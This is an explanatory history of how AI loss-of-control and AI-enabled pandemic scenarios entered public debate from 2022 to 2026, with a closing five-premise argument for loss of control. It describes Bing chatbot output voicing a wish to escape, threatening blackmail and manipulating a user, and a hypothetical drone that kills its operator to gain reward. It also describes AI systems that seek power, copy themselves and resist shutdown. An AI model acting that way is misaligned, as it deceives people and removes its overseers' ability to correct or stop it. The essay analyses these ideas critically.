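# How AI loss of control and engineered pandemics entered mainstream debate, 2022 to 2026

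## Two scenarios of catastrophe and their history before ChatGPT

Public debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe focuses mostly on two scenarios. In one, AI systems escape human control. In the other, AI helps someone engineer a pandemic. Both scenarios predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI released in November 2022, but until then they were topics for specialists, and mostly different specialists studied each one.

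Each scenario is a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. A householder who worries about a burglar at the back window has a rough threat model, and can see from it that a window lock would help and a smoke alarm would not. Spelling out the steps matters because if a harm needs five things to happen, preventing any one of them prevents the harm. This is hard to do, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, still lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

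In the usual loss-of-control scenario, a developer trains a very capable system, but the training leaves it with a goal the developer did not intend. Somebody then deploys it as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision, and gives it access to computer networks, accounts or money. The agent pursues the wrong goal, doing things its overseers would forbid and concealing them. By the time anyone notices, it has copied itself elsewhere or otherwise become hard to switch off. Better training, tighter permissions, closer monitoring or a working off switch could interrupt this sequence.

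The pandemic scenario starts with a person who wants to kill a great many people but lacks the skill to make a biological weapon. The crucial step is that an AI model supplies the missing skill. The person then obtains materials, makes a pathogen and releases it, and it spreads faster than health authorities can respond. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), which draws on the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, very few people both know how to make such weapons and wish to use them, but AI might give the knowledge to those who have only the wish. Companies could prevent such an attack by building models that refuse to help or by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could limit an outbreak with disease surveillance and vaccines.

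### The basic terms

The scenarios differ mainly in whether the harm comes from accident or misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accident risk as harm from systems behaving in unintended ways. The pandemic scenario is misuse, while loss of control is mostly accident, although Bengio and colleagues allow that somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

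Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought that the two categories left out causes they call structural, such as pressure on the engineers who build a system. Investigators found that a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Competition between AI companies could similarly contribute to either scenario.

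Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and papers and found no common one. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a route in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single escape. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: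 deviations that people can contain easily, "bounded" events that they can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and may mean extinction.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse. An existential risk is the most extreme kind, a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts a permanent dystopia as existential because humanity could not recover from it. The Black Death was a catastrophe, but humanity recovered. A person can therefore take AI-assisted pandemics very seriously without expecting them to cause human extinction.

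Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, labour abuses and pollution. They are harder to separate from future risks than people in the debate tend to assume. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. But they kept AI-generated scams and fake intimate images, which already hurt people.

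Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. Suppose forty out of a hundred people manage to mend a dishwasher using a search engine, and fifty-five out of another hundred manage it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is fifteen percentage points. A chatbot that can reproduce the whole repair manual gives no uplift if the manual was already the first search result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes experiments with people as the most direct way to measure uplift on biological tasks, but uses automated tests as a proxy. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often do the same. These tests measure what information a model can provide, but not how much it helps people complete a task.

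Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and politicians regard as important. If a local television station opens every bulletin with car thefts, viewers may come to see car theft as one of the town's worst problems, even if thefts fell that year and viewers' opinion of thieves stayed the same. The distraction argument is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. It relies on an effect of this sort and on the further assumption that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another.

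### Loss of control, from Turing to Musk

The loss-of-control scenario is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected machines to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's Victorian satire *Erewhon* as the precedent. In another warning that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered the remedy of cutting the power "at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

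Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the worry into something closer to a threat model. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a draughts-playing program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener argued that people might understand what a learning machine was doing only long after it had acted, too late to prevent the damage by switching it off. He therefore rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and that its makers can always step in. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that the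 purpose they put into it is the one they want.

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026), misreads this passage. It credits Wiener with a warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives, but the machines in his bottle factory carry out their owner's objective to the letter. In Wiener's day, the press was more interested in automation as a business prospect. A few years after he published *Cybernetics* (1948), Time's *Come the Revolution* portrayed him as a prophet with an audience of hard-headed businessmen.

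Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. A machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His better-known 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity and, as Gizmodo quotes it, predicts an "intelligence explosion" that would make the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Retellings often drop this condition, which makes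 his warning sound like a promotion of the technology.

For decades afterwards, the idea appeared mainly in science fiction and among small groups of enthusiasts. One of these groups, the Singularity Institute in California, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. The subject gained academic standing in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people could pursue almost any goal and would be very hard to correct. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, some of which was journalism.

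Famous readers did more than reviewers to spread Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 both men signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks. The letter asked for research into making AI reliable and beneficial, but the BBC reported in its headline that experts had pledged to rein in AI research, which the letter did not promise.

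In much of the coverage, reporters quoted an alarming sentence from a celebrity and spent little time on the argument that Wiener had made and Bostrom had extended, while picture editors illustrated the story with the robot from *The Terminator*. Researchers who built AI systems were often irritated. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he worried about evil killer robots about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. An American technology think-tank went further and gave its mocking annual "Luddite Award" to the alarmists, including Musk and Hawking.

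### Engineered pandemics, from bird flu to a list of chemicals

The second scenario, an engineered pandemic, developed among virologists, public-health officials and arms-control diplomats, and for most of its history had nothing to do with AI. Its standard example of a non-state attacker is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the case to suggest what such a group might do with AI's help. The cult also tried biological weapons but failed, despite having money and trained scientists. The failure could mean that the barrier is know-how, which AI might provide, or that the practical work is too hard even for people who have it.

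In 2011 the danger of an engineered pandemic seemed to come from respectable laboratories. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier spread between mammals. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the methods, an extraordinary request in biology.

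Fouchier, Kawaoka and their defenders argued for publication, saying that health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for and that vaccine makers could prepare. Critics replied that the work might give terrorists a recipe, and that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. *The New York Times* sided with the critics in an editorial, "An Engineered Doomsday". Flu researchers suspended the experiments in January 2012, at first for sixty days and in the end for about a year. The advisory board reversed its position in March, and both papers appeared in full that spring and summer. The argument never really ended, and the American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 before allowing them again in 2017.

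Covid-19 then gave the public direct experience of a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that lockdowns caused a global recession and still did not prevent millions of deaths, and that the omicron variant infected about half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. The unresolved dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which did not involve AI either, brought the term "gain-of-function" from specialist journals into televised Senate hearings.

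The link to AI came from a drug company. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, how somebody might misuse drug-discovery software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had a program that normally proposes molecules for medicines look for toxic ones instead. They ran it overnight, and in less than six hours it listed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds that it predicted would be worse. The result disturbed both men, and they stopped. Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 and briefed the White House science office.

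Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many compounds it then generates, but did not test whether the new compounds were toxic. Experts disagreed about how much that mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist, thought that a quick supply of candidates could still help a weapon-maker work faster. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected to the alarm itself because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents.

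The exercise dealt only with chemicals and took place entirely on a computer. Unlike a toxic chemical, a pathogen copies itself and spreads, which is why a small release could become a pandemic. The exercise also did not measure uplift, since the users were professionals working with their own software.

Writers began to blur the distinction between chemical and biological weapons almost at once. King's College London (2022), the university of one co-author, used the ambiguous word "biochemical" in the title *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*. Tech Brew (2022) went further on 18 March, saying that such algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". Researchers blurred the distinction too. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly describe the output as chemical agents, but under the heading "Bioterrorism", in a passage about engineered pandemics.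 They add that similar methods could produce deadlier and more transmissible pathogens, which may be true but needs separate evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 40,000 molecules as empirical proof of "biorisks". *Dark Speculation* cites them under "Bioweapon Catastrophes", then illustrates the danger with a nerve-agent attack on a subway, although nerve agents are chemical weapons.

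### Autumn 2022

By the autumn of 2022 each scenario had its own experts. AI safety researchers worked in a few institutes and companies, and biosecurity specialists worked in universities, health agencies and arms-control bodies. Some funders and institutes took an interest in both fields. After Covid-19 the public listened to biosecurity specialists about pandemics, though rarely about AI, and neither group had much of a public audience for the idea of an AI catastrophe. Even specialists in AI policy often had other dangers in mind. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe surveyed the field in 2019, their examples were deepfakes, drones, car crashes and nuclear deterrence, and they mentioned biotechnology as a field from which AI policy might learn.

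Research on algorithmic bias led the public debate on AI ethics. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in a Florida county to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph erred on up to 35% of darker-skinned women and on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, was reported around the world. These researchers could point to error rates in products already on sale and to people those errors had hurt. Politicians took notice, and in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Its five principles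 dealt with safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and the right to a human alternative.

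## How loss of control became front-page news, November 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days. Hardly anyone connected it with catastrophe at first. Teachers worried about pupils cheating on homework, and concerns then spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs, according to Fortune (2023). Coverage picked up in January and February 2023, according to Columbia Journalism Review, around the time Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and Google announced a competitor, Bard.

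Readers of Bostrom's argument in 2014 had to imagine a machine that could converse, plan and write software. In early 2023 they could try one. This made talk of very capable machines sound less like science fiction and gave editors a product to attach the story to, although fluent conversation is no evidence that a machine would escape its makers.

### The Bing transcripts

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times and one of the testers, chatted with it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. The newspaper published his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), along with the full transcript.

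Roose brought up Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot's first reply was that it had nothing to hide. Roose then suggested what such a self might wish for, including different rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot generated the lines later reported around the world, about wanting to be free of the Bing team, escape the chat box and be alive, only after this prompting. They began with "If I have a shadow self" and followed a preface that described the exercise as an experiment. After further questions, it generated a message about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, which Microsoft's filter seems to have deleted at once. For much of the second hour, it generated declarations of love and claims that Roose did not love his wife.

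Headline writers quoted the wish but left out the "if". The Times put "I Want to Be Alive" above the transcript, and Fortune did the same with Pringle (2023), *‘I want to be alive’*. Roose was more careful. He told readers that he had pushed the system on purpose, that it could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out, and that it might have been echoing science fiction. But he also wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He now worried that they would learn to manipulate people and perhaps one day do dangerous things themselves.

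Microsoft gave a more mundane explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, telling users that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it tended to answer in the tone of the person questioning it. Within days, Microsoft had capped conversations at five turns a session and 50 turns a day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. The episode does not meet any of the definitions of loss of control, because Microsoft regained control by changing a setting.

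It was, however, decent evidence for the narrower claim that a very large company had released a product without knowing how it would behave. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had produced those lines, and that nobody could have discovered such things in a laboratory. The second statement looks weak, because Fortune (2023) found that an earlier version had similarly abused a user in India months before, telling him he was "irrelevant and doomed".

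The strange transcripts also led reporters to people who had worried about AI for years. *The Overton Window widens*, a list of press coverage that an AI-safety writer compiled in March 2023, includes a Time story about Bing output threatening to blackmail and hack the philosopher Seth Lazar. Time's reporter sought comment from Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, who compared such systems to an alien with inscrutable motives. The list shows that the extinction scenario had also appeared in Vox and The New York Times by then. Several academics disliked the coverage. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University complained to Columbia Journalism Review of the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding of AI.

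### The pause letter and the Time article

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter that Musk and Hawking signed, responded with a new letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which was dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and policymakers would work on new regulators, audits, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm.

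The letter's central passage is a series of questions about whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace them, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two concern the scenario that Wiener and Good described. People who cared mainly about disinformation or unemployment could also sign sincerely, which helps explain why the list of signatories grew so long. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the first day, and the total eventually reached 31,810.

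In a footnote, the organisers listed technologies on which society had already "hit pause", including human cloning and gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research is an awkward precedent, because the disputed bird flu papers came out in full while the researchers' own pause was still in force.

Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, but Musk had been giving similar warnings since 2014. Yoshua Bengio's signature was more unusual. Bengio, who founded the Montreal institute Mila, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. That made his opinion of AI much harder for reporters to dismiss than Musk's. Mila announced his decision on its website in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

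OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment on the request on the first day, and no leading company announced a pause afterwards. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The organisers also corrected an exaggerated version of their demand. They explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

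Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it far too mild. He explained his reasons in Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in Time on 29 March. He granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought making superhuman AI safe could take decades, with no second attempt if the first one failed. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for armies. He also wanted governments to shut down the big computer clusters, track chip sales and, as a last resort, destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined the agreement. He accepted that this meant running some risk of nuclear war.

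Readers remembered Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes, which is easy to misreport. He was proposing a treaty that states would enforce by military means, much as some have bombed unfinished reactors, and he was not inviting private citizens to attack anything. Whether the proposal is sane depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Risking war may be worthwhile if extinction is nearly certain otherwise, but it is much harder to defend at the 5% or 10% probability that many researchers gave when asked.

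The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought up the article at the White House press briefing. He read out Yudkowsky's phrase that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the president's press secretary, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. According to the White House (2023) transcript, there was laughter, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama. She said several times that the administration had a comprehensive process under way and had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the previous October. That document deals with present harms such as discrimination and violations of privacy, whereas Doocy had asked about extinction.

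Doocy had quoted only part of Yudkowsky's claim. In the full sentence, which Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed, Yudkowsky called everyone's death the most likely result of building a "superhumanly smart AI" under conditions like the present ones. Doocy then asked whether President Biden worried that AI might become self-aware. Neither the letter nor Yudkowsky's argument assumes that it would, just as Wiener's example of a bottle factory bankrupting its owner doesn't assume that the factory is conscious.

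Some politicians erred in the opposite direction. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. OpenAI had trained the model on a huge amount of human writing, including writing about chemistry, and the model had not chosen to learn it. When people pointed this out, Murphy replied that it was easy to shame policymakers over terminology and that his premise was right.

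### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had resigned from Google. He was one of the three "godfathers" of modern AI, with Bengio and LeCun. In March he had said in an American television interview that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, but his resignation made a far better story because it looked like a sacrifice. Hinton said he had left so that he could speak freely, although he also told the BBC that at his age it was time to retire.

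Several newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to denounce it. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) noted that he corrected this on Twitter the same day and said Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton's reasons were more specific than most of the headlines. According to Fortune's headline for Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, he regretted his life's work because "bad actors" might use it, which is a worry about misuse. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he described a nightmare scenario in which misuse leads to loss of control. A ruler like Vladimir Putin could allow robots to set their own sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that help with a larger one, as hailing a taxi helps with catching a flight. A robot might eventually adopt the sub-goal of getting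 more power, because power helps with nearly everything.

He also explained why he thought machines would overtake people. Many copies of a digital model can learn separately and instantly share the results, as if ten thousand people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. At the time, he thought chatbots already had more general knowledge than people but reasoned less well.

Hinton was less settled on what to do. He told the BBC that development should not stop, because the benefits would exceed the risks in the short term and China would take the lead if America halted. But the Independent's subheading for Griffin and Massie (2023), *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google and gives warning*, was that companies should not "scale this up more" until they knew whether they could control it. Allowing research while forbidding bigger models would reconcile the two positions, but that is close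 to the pause he had just called impractical. Hinton said he was an expert on the science and not on policy, and reporters perhaps should have taken that more seriously.

### Altman before the Senate

Two weeks later, the warning came from the head of a company that sold AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by a software clone of his voice. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

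In an exchange recorded in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Blumenthal read aloud a sentence Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman did not correct him and talked about jobs at some length, adding that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was.

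Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". CBS News took the headline of *Father of ChatGPT* from the phrase. Altman did not mention extinction in that answer, but a listener could take the phrase to mean lost elections, lost jobs or human extinction.

He wanted licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Later in the hearing he proposed a new agency to issue the licences, and as an example of what to test he gave a loss-of-control scenario, a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto other computers. Montgomery disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Marcus thought that machines with general human-level intelligence might be 50 years away, and most of his testimony concerned lies, manipulation and bad medical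 advice.

Senators seemed delighted that a company was asking for regulation. A company's warning about its own product usually carries weight because it goes against the company's interest, but Altman's request for licensing was not plainly against OpenAI's, since a licence can also protect the firms that already hold one. Fortune saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

### Twenty-two words

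On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of three of the leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

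Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had deliberately kept the text short. He explained in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that people who disagreed about the nature of the danger or the remedy could still sign, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Unlike the pause letter, which had called on companies to act within a definite period and which few employees of the leading laboratories had signed, the new statement made no specific request. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

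The statement did not set out a threat model, the steps by which AI could cause extinction, so nobody could check it or work out from it which safeguard to build first. Roose noticed the gap at the time, writing that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining how that would happen". The statement did show that many well-informed people, several of them with money at stake, were willing to put their names to the word "extinction", so it was no longer plausible that only cranks took the possibility seriously. It gave no estimate of how probable extinction was.

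The centre's own publicists headed the press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk, whereas the signatories had agreed only on its priority. Roose's opening paragraph also turns the statement about priority into one about size. The sentence they signed mentioned pandemics only as a comparison, and the signatories were not warning that AI would help to cause one.

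Politicians reacted faster than they had in March, most visibly in Britain. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and his office afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. When the statement came out, he assured the public that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and in June he announced an international summit, which was held at Bletchley Park that November. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), replied that the executives were distracting people from harm their products were already causing.

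### "Half of AI researchers"

In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in Time that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or higher. The figure, which was cited repeatedly that spring, came from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, replied. The questionnaire took around 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". Tegmark's number resembles the answers to several of its questions, but the famous version comes from one, which asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly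 permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer among the 162 people who answered that question was 10%, so at least half of them gave that much or more.

Ezra Klein of The New York Times quoted the question word for word in his March column, along with the median answer. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two campaigners who had previously attacked social media, gave a popular talk called "The AI Dilemma", in which they attributed the view to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". That was the number who had answered any part of the survey, and most of them never saw the question. Harris's website attributed the view to half of all AI researchers and mentioned only extinction, omitting disempowerment. The version on NBC compared AI to an aeroplane that half the engineers who built it say has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. Unlike aircraft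 engineers, who can draw on decades of crash data, the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist, and many had no part in building the systems on the market.

Rebuttals also overstated their case. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* called the claim false. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a post from May 2023, emphasized a 4% response rate, calculated by dividing 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted. But AI Impacts had put different questions to different people, so most of those counted as nonrespondents had not declined to answer this one. The actual response rate was 17%, which is low but fairly ordinary for an unsolicited survey of busy people.

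Responses to a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI support a similar figure. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. The median was 5%. A quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, so a campaigner on the other side could have said, just as accurately, that one in four AI researchers saw no danger.

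People whom AI Impacts asked about extinction from any kind of AI advance gave a median probability of 5%, while others gave 10% for extinction through loss of control alone. These estimates are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI and so cannot be more likely. With so few answers, chance might have explained the difference, but the pattern recurred in 2023, when the same group surveyed 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, reports a median of 10% among the 661 people who answered the question about control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the general question. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes an outcome easier to picture, and so makes it seem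 more probable.

The larger survey nonetheless gave the popular claim stronger support. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the threshold as "greater than 10%" in its text but "10% or higher" in the caption to its chart, and the difference matters because so many people chose round numbers.

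It is harder to settle whether worried people were more likely to answer the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported suspicions that AI Impacts' funders, who had also backed campaigns on existential risk, had influenced the framing. AI Impacts wrote in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that it usually paid participants in order to attract people who weren't worried. Self-selection can matter a great deal. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the researchers' figure, although they answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

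Even a perfectly representative survey would show only what researchers believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with most of the basic ideas of AI safety, however skilled they were at machine learning. Their guesses are some evidence that the risk is not negligible, but they don't measure how large it is.

### The drone that killed its operator

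On 1 June, a story broke about an AI-controlled drone that had reportedly killed its operator in a simulation. It came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the United States Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, had given the week before at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to a summary on the society's website, the air force had trained the drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final permission. The drone gained points for destroying sites and lost points when the operator refused permission, so it killed the operator. After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to send the refusals.

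News sites around the world ran the story, many with a picture or mention of *The Terminator*. It seemed to provide an example the loss-of-control argument had always lacked, of a military system turning on the person in charge of it, though only in a simulation.

Within a day an air force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, which the air force had never run. The society added the correction to its summary on 2 June, and most large outlets reported it, but people went on citing the original story for months.

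The story had convinced so many readers partly because it fitted the theory. A machine pursues its assigned target to the letter, like Wiener's bottle factory, and removes the human who gets in the way. Whoever invented the example was illustrating that argument, so the example could not also test it. Hamilton maintained that the air force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may have been right, but that conclusion came from the argument, and newspapers had presented it for two days as an experimental result.

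## The argument that AI could escape human control, and the objections to it

The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story never existed, but the argument that the story illustrated does. In 2023 it reached the public mostly in fragments, such as an open letter without steps or an alarming sentence from a famous scientist. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI systems will exceed human ability in the skills that matter for keeping control, such as planning, programming, research and persuasion.
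2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that keeps hold of resources and avoids shutdown.
4. People will give such systems the means to act in the world, or the systems will obtain them.
5. People will not correct the systems in time.

A system's goal here means the outcome its behaviour consistently brings about. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, so the argument does not depend on machines having feelings or malice.

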